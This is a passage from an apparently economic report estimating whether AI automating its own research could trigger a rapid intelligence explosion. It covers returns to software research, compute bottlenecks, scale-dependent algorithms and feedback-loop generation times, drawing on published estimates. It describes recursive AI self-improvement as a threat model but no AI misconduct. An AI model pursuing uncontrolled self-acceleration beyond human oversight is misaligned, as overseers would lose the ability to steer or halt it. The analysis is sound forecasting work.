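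This version assumes that data and each kind of compute grow in proportion to output. It omits chip research, the largest contributor in the calibration by Davidson and colleagues, so the two conditions are not interchangeable.

Cunningham and colleagues had enough data to roughly estimate only the first term. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. One point on the index corresponds to about 15% more effective compute. They set the returns to research at 1, since software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself if AI that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15%.

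The estimate of the actual effect comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, or about 0.6 of the gain needed for the loop. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from staff's impressions and because labour is only one input to research. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was rising, so the latest point may have added more than 9%.

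Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the evidence for a bottleneck is too weak to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Two months after the calibration, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is a reason to think the software loop has strengthened.

The economic terms could make up the difference, especially if output means an AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that this revenue has tripled each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold and software efficiency threefold. Effective compute has therefore grown 12- to 15-fold a year. If better AI caused all the revenue growth, each 1% increase in effective compute raised revenue by about 0.4%, so the second term is about 0.4 even without counting data. The sum is then about 1, including the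 0.6 from the software loop. If compute is two-thirds of research spending, the third term adds nearly 0.3.

This calculation is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. Some of the revenue came from customers who discovered what existing AI could do. AI companies also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on expectations as well as sales. And one company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry cannot.

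So far, $y$ appears to have been small for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three years.

The value of $y$ could stay small even if the software loop accelerated. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Code and algorithms are easy to test automatically, so AI might improve quickly at optimising them and slowly at work where success is harder to measure. AI research would then speed up without producing the extra output that the economic loops need.

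An appendix to the paper also divides software research into work that reduces the compute needed to train AI and work that reduces the compute needed to run it. Progress in each helps the other, since better-trained AI finds ways to run AI with less compute, and running AI with less compute allows more AI researchers to work on training.

As with software and hardware, progress in training methods and running costs can accelerate together even if neither would accelerate alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in training methods speeds up research on training by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in running costs speeds up research on running costs by 0.7%. These effects fall short of 1 by 0.2 and 0.3. Progress in both accelerates if the product of their effects on each other is greater than the product of the shortfalls, which is 0.06. Effects of 0.3 in each direction are enough, because their product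 is 0.09.

The evidence on this second loop is mixed. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people could keep making gains at about $2,500 per 1%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that spending more on running AI researchers currently adds little. Yet OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company found the extra use worth the money.

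## How quickly software research meets diminishing returns

With a fixed stock of chips, AI progress accelerates only if $r$, the returns to software research, is greater than 1. Nobody can yet measure $r$ for the relevant case, in which AI does all the research, so researchers estimate it from years when people did the work. Most of their central estimates lie between 0.8 and 2.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

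The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The idea production function shows why this ratio is exact only when growth is steady. Write $g_A$ for the growth rate of software and $g_R$ for the growth rate of research effort. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{\dot g_A}{g_A} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$$

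The left side is the proportional change in software's growth rate. With steady growth it is zero, and $\lambda/\beta$ equals $g_A/g_R$. Otherwise,

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} + \frac{1}{\beta g_R}\cdot\frac{\dot g_A}{g_A}$$

Suppose efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the simple ratio is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The true $r$ is then about 1.4 if software's growth rate is also rising by 20% a year, and about 0.6 if it is falling by 20% a year. Cunningham and colleagues think growth was reasonably steady in the past, but they don't expect that to last if AI starts to accelerate its own development. The simple ratio is therefore least reliable for data from 2026, when progress at Anthropic sped up.

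A long record doesn't always solve the problem, because in this equation software's growth rate approaches its steady value at a rate of $\lambda g_R$. If effort grows by 10% a year and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the remaining gap closes by only about 4% a year. Erdil and colleagues warn that the simple ratio can mislead when $\lambda$ is small, and in their study of chess programs the ratio is too high.

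Estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately is even harder, because technology and research effort usually grow together. In United States data from 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 annual observations provide only about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that $\lambda$ was zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity.

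The length of a takeoff depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ themselves as well as on their ratio. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses averages from three fields of AI research, with $\lambda$ at 1.40 and $\beta$ at 1.01. With these values and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. But a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, which is hard to believe. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and the same ratio, $r$, of 1.39, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years.

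### Estimates from chess, research papers and company budgets

Chess provides some of the best data. Erdil and colleagues built a detailed record of progress from strength ratings for successive versions of Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted ratings into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power.

For computer vision, they had only an average rate of improvement. They started with a wide range of possible values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and gave more weight to those that fitted the data. They measured research effort by counting the authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). Eth and Davidson collect these results and add their own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

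| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Computing power for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | Computing power to solve a problem | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Compute to train a system to a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Data needed in training | 1.6 |
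| Solvers for logic puzzles | Computing power to solve a problem | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Computing power to solve a problem | About 4 |

The last estimate divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson say this estimate needs "an especially large grain of salt". The estimate for computer vision is the most relevant to modern AI, but its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

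Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.7 and 0.4.

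Papers are a poor measure of the work that goes into a language model, since much of it consists of training models and never leads to a publication. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year ($g = 1.3$) and its staff about 2.3-fold ($g = 0.85$). They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that software efficiency tripled each year ($g = 1.1$). These figures give

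$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Estimates of $r$ from company data are therefore just below 1, while those from papers on language models are well above 1. None of these estimates accounts for a shortage of experiment compute. Accounting for it would reduce every estimate to a third of its value in Ho and Whitfill's simplest calculation.

The weights are uncertain too. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute was 59% of the total. That share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity, and uses a broader set of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, an input that has recently grown very quickly.

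### Whose work to count

OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from outside the company. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", which were inspired by work in computer vision. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than at AI companies, so counting academic work would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of $r$. Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to leave academic work out, since ideas developed on small academic computers may not work at the scale of the largest models.

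The choice of which researchers to count matters most in a young field. The number of people working on the leading systems starts near zero and can grow many times faster than the number in all related research. The same software improvement can then give a low $r$ with the first count and a high $r$ with the second.

Other kinds of software avoid some of these problems but may not resemble AI research closely enough. Solvers for logic puzzles and linear programming don't usually use deep learning, and problems with exact answers may have more or fewer easy improvements to find. Eth and Davidson give chess less weight for the same reason, although the clearest jump in Stockfish's record came in 2020, when its developers added neural-network methods. The estimate for reinforcement learning is closer to current AI, but it measures savings in data instead of compute.

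Even the vision estimate measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. OpenAI found that the two fell at almost the same rate in image recognition, with training compute halving every 16 months and running compute every 15. There is less evidence that they fall at similar rates for language models.

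Eth and Davidson's best guess for $r$ is 1 to 4, higher than the vision data alone suggest. They think $r$ could be up to twice as high once they include post-training (refining a model after its main training), and perhaps twice as high again to allow for new abilities. They support the first adjustment with an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improves models about as fast as better training algorithms do. But faster progress raises $r$ only if effort hasn't also grown faster, and work on post-training has probably grown very quickly from a small base.

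*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls software research perhaps the most relevant proxy with reasonable data, but finds the evidence on its returns inconclusive. It concludes that developers should prepare for the possibility that the returns are high enough for growth to accelerate.

All these estimates also depend on using the idea production function far outside its usual range. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but full automation could multiply the AI workforce by orders of magnitude in a few years. The function implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

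### How fast AI software improves

Estimates of $r$ for current AI depend heavily on how fast its software is improving, and published figures for that rate range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

The lowest figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. They leave out post-training, which has become a large part of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that found gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated gains of threefold a year, based on models released between 2012 and 2023.

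Broader measures give higher figures. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025 for all stages of development together. Chan and colleagues cite a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues that also provides the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest figure Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year for all stages together, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

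The table shows the value of $r$ that each figure implies if research effort doubles or triples each year, the range that Cunningham and colleagues report for staff growth at leading AI companies. It uses the simple ratio, so it assumes steady growth.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.58 |
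| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Compute for a given level on many benchmarks | 6.3-fold | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The highest value of $r$ is nine times the lowest. In Davidson and Houlden's software-only model, progress slows almost at once with the lowest value, while with the highest it accelerates strongly until software approaches its limits.

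The extreme values are less plausible than those in the middle. The figure for small models is weak evidence about the systems that would do AI research. The tenfold figure is more relevant, but it includes the benefits of better training data, much of which AI companies pay outside specialists to produce. Staff numbers don't include those specialists. If spending on data has grown faster than staff, an $r$ of 2.1 or 3.3 is too high.

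The choice of task can matter as much as the stage. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's findings that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every 4 months for the board game Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The last two figures come from rougher analyses over shorter periods. Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of this.

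Better data on recent models would narrow the range. AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, and Cunningham and colleagues consider estimates for models released since 2024 uncertain. A change in the pace of software progress would matter most for these models.

### Checking the loop against AI's effect on researchers

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining software loop, 15% more research effort per index point against about 9% observed, assumes that $r$ is 1. More generally, the condition is

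$$r \times 6.5 \times u > 1$$

where $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on how a model's score rises with training compute.

If $r$ is 0.83, the threshold rises to about 18%. It falls to about 9%, the same as the observed gain, if $r$ is 1.7, and to about 7% if $r$ is 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends partly on their choice of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. A sixfold yearly gain, with the same growth in effort, would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold.

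But the 9% is probably too high, because it comes from treating the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported as a fourfold increase in all research effort. If AI made only the staff four times as productive, and labour accounts for a third of research input, total research effort rose about 1.6-fold over the 16 index points, or 3% per point. The loop would then need an $r$ of about 5. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Even if these applied to all research input, they would give only 2% to 4% per point.

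The gain per point is probably also rising. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In the company's comparison of research decisions, its 2025 models made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code does not necessarily mean more research progress.

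An average over 16 points would not show a change of this kind. Suppose AI doubled research productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, more than the loop needs when $r$ is 1.

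## Whether better software needs more computing power

The main objection to holding chips fixed is that software researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips might have plenty of ideas and no way to find out which ones work. A second, independent problem is that many of the best algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, so finding more of them might achieve little if training runs stopped growing.

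### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

Experiments already use most of the compute that AI companies devote to research and development. The share was 90% at OpenAI in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open language models. A high share means that companies value experiments, but it doesn't measure how far extra labour could make up for a shortage of them.

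That depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, written $\sigma$ (sigma). Let $L$ be research labour, $X$ experiment compute and $w$ the weight on compute. Research effort is then

$$R=\left(wX^{\rho}+(1-w)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, this becomes $R = X^{w}L^{1-w}$. In the table, the two inputs have equal weights, and labour increases from 1 while compute stays at 1.

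| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the available computing power sets a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and calculate that 900 times as much labour would make progress 15 times as fast. The same calculation gives 7.5 times with an elasticity of 0.83 and about 4 times with 0.71. At a steady pace, three years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 6, so a modest reduction in the elasticity could overturn their main result.

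The elasticity also determines whether progress can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case. In this report's notation:

- **Elasticity above 1:** $r$ must be greater than 1.
- **Elasticity of 1:** $r$ multiplied by labour's weight, $1-w$, must be greater than 1.
- **Elasticity below 1:** $\beta$ must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

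Whitfill and Wu find a negative $\beta$ fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. An elasticity of 1 explains the threefold reduction in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and labour has one-third, $r$ has to exceed 3.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution in other industries are mostly below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts $\rho$ between −1.2 and −0.15, equivalent to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute have equal weights, unlimited labour with fixed compute would make progress only 2 to 100 times as fast. A post from Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing to argue that a software-only acceleration would die out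 before efficiency had improved tenfold.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on the falling price of compute relative to salaries. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute can easily replace labour. If the mix barely changes, more of one input is of little use without more of the other.

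Measuring research compute by its raw quantity gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. Counting "near-frontier" experiments instead, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, gave −0.10. The number of these experiments is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The second estimate is negative, which is impossible in this model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

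The results differ because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Training runs grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. Over the same years, labour's share of research costs fell. If the relevant input is compute, companies were switching to it as it became cheaper. If the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on them even as they became more expensive, presumably because they could not do without them.

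Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments per company, whose effect they wanted to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the close fit is weak evidence for that version. They acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

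The raw-compute estimate has problems too. If it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed completely. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one of them, which calculates the price of compute differently, lowers the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to be conclusive.

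### More research from each chip

Eth and Davidson point out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, which could remove the ceiling on research effort. If a test model needs half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Labour and experiments then both double when software efficiency doubles, so research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity. The condition for acceleration is again that $r$ is greater than 1.

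Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware if they can keep learning from test models of a fixed ability. If experiments have to keep up with the best models, the number stays the same, because better algorithms improve test runs and the largest training runs in the same proportion. A company that could run ten near-frontier experiments before an algorithmic improvement could still run only ten afterwards. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

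Forethought answers that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell substantially, but software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that software progress does not strictly require near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, since over the same decade companies hired many more researchers and gave them far more compute in absolute terms.

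Companies could also learn more from smaller experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one large one. If that ratio stays fixed, it doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could in effect run more and more experiments with the same compute. Chan and colleagues point out that extrapolating from very small runs already works for some purposes, such as predicting how a language model improves with size.

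Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments. They could choose more promising ideas, design experiments to address several questions at once, and stop failing runs early. In a survey cited by Forethought, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Manufacturing studies usually measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them more able or faster, and the ratio of labour to capital in their data varies by only about a factor of two. Using these studies to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in AI labour means extrapolating far beyond the data.

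Estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find ways to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks by concentrating on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better tools around a finished model.

For these reasons, Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that this range makes little difference early in an explosion. But the difference is larger than this suggests. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises 10-fold if the elasticity is 0.83 and 32-fold if it is 1. With a million times the labour, it rises 24-fold or 1,000-fold. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year on the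 same chips. It bases this estimate mainly on conversations with AI researchers and on the judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible.

METR's 2026 experiment with NanoGPT gives a little direct evidence. Its budgets covered both running the AI agents and the chips for their experiments, so more money could buy more experiments, but progress still stalled. This suggests that the agents ran out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. However, the experiment was a single run on a very small model, where experiments are cheap.

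Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on substitution inconclusive and propose that AI companies test it themselves. A company could give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the elasticity of substitution is low.

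### Algorithms that need scale

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if algorithms work about as well at one scale as at another. The biggest advance in language models did not meet this condition. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy.

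Most of the tested changes made less than a twofold difference. Applied together to an LSTM, the type of network that language models used before the transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold improvement. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, so combining estimates for individual discoveries can exaggerate progress.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The part of a model's prediction error that training can remove shrank in proportion to $T^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $T^{-0.093}$ for transformers, where $T$ is training compute. To match an LSTM trained with $T$ operations, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to $T^{0.067/0.093}$, or $T^{0.72}$. The transformer's advantage grows as $T^{0.28}$, so it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in $T$.

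At the scale of the largest models in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, this gives an advantage of about 77-fold. At the scale of typical notable models in 2023, which used about 10²² operations, the advantage is 352-fold. The transformer's estimated advantage grew more than fourfold only because training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the 352 by 3.7 for the switch to the Chinchilla rule and by 2.6 for the other improvements they count, for a total of 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which both help more at larger scales, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

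The 3,360-fold estimate for 2023 is an extrapolation to about five orders of magnitude more compute than was used to train the largest models in the experiments, which had 29 million parameters. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the results at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress across this range, so the general pattern is more certain than the exact figure.

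Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to calculate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. Historical data may therefore overstate $r$ for a fixed stock of chips, as Chan and colleagues warn.

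Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the effect of scale. They assume a constant twofold gain from "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both studies the gain increased with compute. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has driven much of the recent progress, may also depend on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often can't solve any. Nobody has measured how the gain from this kind of training changes with compute.

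Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of software progress depend on the model used as the baseline. Suppose developers keep training mixture-of-experts models of the same design with ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming the twofold gain over the transformer is constant.

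### When better algorithms add nothing

Cunningham and colleagues show how far this could go with a deliberately extreme equation. The usual assumption is that capability equals the quality of the algorithms, $A$, multiplied by training compute, $T$. In the extreme case,

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $C$ now stands for capability. Algorithms help only as long as $A$ is less than $T$. Beyond that point, capability stays at $T^2$ until training compute grows.

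| | $A$ | $T$ | Usual assumption, $A\times T$ | Extreme case, $\min(A,T)\times T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute also grows tenfold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers usually measure software progress as the growth in capability that compute does not explain. In the extreme case, better algorithms give no benefit until more compute is available. Researchers would then record no progress when the algorithms improved and a tenfold gain later, when only the chips had changed. Even if an explosion in AI research produced much better algorithms overnight, a company would have to wait for chips to benefit from them.

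A company with a fixed stock of computing power could put more of it into one training run. If final training uses 10% of research compute, using all of that compute for the final run would make the run ten times larger, enough to almost double an advantage like the transformer's. But the company would have no compute left for experiments.

The past may also be a poor guide to what researchers would do with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies developed algorithms for large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have little reason to look for methods that need a much larger computer, and no way to test them. They would instead look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they have, as some academic laboratories do now. Gundlach and colleagues found less than a 100-fold gain at small scales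 in 11 years. That is not encouraging, but the leading companies were mostly working on algorithms for large scales.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely, because a company would have far more chips when AI takes over its research than companies had in 2017 or 2023. Many algorithms that work only at that scale might still be undiscovered, and AI researchers could find them without new hardware. Progress at 10¹⁸ operations is weak evidence of how many such algorithms there are.

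Scale dependence also matters for regulation. If most improvements need larger training runs, a cap on the size of those runs would restrain AI for longer than Eth and Davidson feared. Suppressing new algorithms while compute kept growing would be harder, because the advantage of a scale-dependent improvement grows with compute and becomes easier to notice. Forethought gives the example that even a badly built transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM.

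### What changes when compute can grow

Both problems are smaller in economy-wide models, because AI helps to pay for more chips and to improve them. More chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. If the elasticity is below 1 and AI labour is plentiful, research effort grows about as fast as experiment compute instead of reaching a fixed ceiling. The idea production function then implies that the growth rate of software approaches $r$ times that of experiment compute. With an $r$ of 1.2, software would improve about 4.2-fold a year if experiment compute grew at the recent 3.3-fold rate for AI chips, but only 1.4-fold a year if it grew by 35%.

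This does not help if research requires near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments rises only when research compute grows faster than the largest training run. Many of the shortest takeoffs in the Full Takeoff Model depend on the largest run growing faster instead, as a company devotes a rapidly rising share of the world's chips to it. The model includes compute for experiments but not the need for experiments to get larger. GATE leaves out experiment compute, so chip growth in GATE can relieve only the shortage of training compute.

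Both models also treat better software and more chips as interchangeable. If how well an algorithm works depends on how much computing power it has, this assumption overstates progress while software is ahead of the chips and understates it when the chips catch up. One reviewer of the Full Takeoff Model gave an example of such an understatement, calculating that transformers bring an extra 150-fold gain at very large scales.

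Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption when they set the threshold for a self-sustaining software loop at 15% more research effort per index point. Their data show how capability responds to training compute, and they assume it responds equally to better algorithms. If better algorithms on fixed chips added only half as much capability, the threshold would be about 31%. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to AI efficiency does not resolve the question, because his model deliberately excludes shortages of both experiment and training compute.

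In the extreme case, once algorithms have advanced further than chips, a tenfold increase in training compute raises capability a hundredfold, and better software adds nothing. The rate at which new chips reach the largest training runs would then limit the speed of takeoff.

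## How long each feedback loop takes, from training runs to chip factories

The speed of a feedback loop depends on its strength, which is how much AI improves each time the loop goes round, and on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. A loop that quadruples AI's efficiency every four years averages only 41% growth a year, while one that adds just 20% per round but completes a round every month multiplies efficiency almost ninefold in a year.

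The loops that seem most likely to sustain an acceleration are also the slowest. The table's estimates for the first three loops come from Davidson and colleagues' *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Each rough probability is for that loop accelerating without help from the others, leaving aside regulation and conflict. For the investment loop, the table gives the range of construction times for very large data centres from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

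| Loop | Slowest step in each round | Time for that step | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new AI model | About 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Making a new stock of chips | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building chip factories | Years | 80% |
| Investment | Building data centres | 1 to 3.6 years | No estimate |

The combined threshold for explosive growth doesn't account for these delays. When AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, two-thirds of the sum comes from hardware research, so the benefits could take years to arrive after an economy passes the threshold.

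### Fixed and shrinking generation times

The idea production function treats progress as continuous, as if every improvement immediately sped up the search for the next. Ord instead models progress as a series of separate rounds. Growth can then reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the length of each round, shrinks towards zero quickly enough that all the rounds together take a finite amount of time.

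Ord's example of a loop that meets this condition comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (one year, then six months, and so on), and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The table compares four loops whose first round takes 12 months. If each round doubles AI's efficiency, 10 rounds improve it a thousandfold and 20 rounds improve it a millionfold.

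| Length of each round | Months for 10 rounds | Months for 20 rounds | Months for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 120 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 12 months divided by the number of the round (12, 6, 4, 3...) | 35 | 43 | 62 |
| Half the previous round, but at least 1 month | 28.5 | 38.5 | 118.5 |
| Half the previous round, with no minimum | Just under 24 | Just under 24 | Just under 24 |

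Only the loop with no minimum round length reaches infinity at a finite date. If each round takes 12 months divided by its number, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit.

A one-month minimum for each round prevents improvement from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays the thousandfold improvement by less than five months. Ord's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt a literal singularity but a much weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff. Takeoff speed depends more on how long the minimum is. If no round could take less than six months, the thousandfold improvement would take five and a half years.

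Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of AI improvement can take. The tools around an AI model can change in seconds, the main training of a model takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower parts change too. He describes a plausible explosion in which the growth rate rises as AI takes over the work, levels off once rounds cannot get any shorter, and falls as AI approaches some ceiling.

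Shorter doubling times would not show that the generation time was falling, because each round could be bringing a larger improvement instead. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Software and the time it takes to train AI

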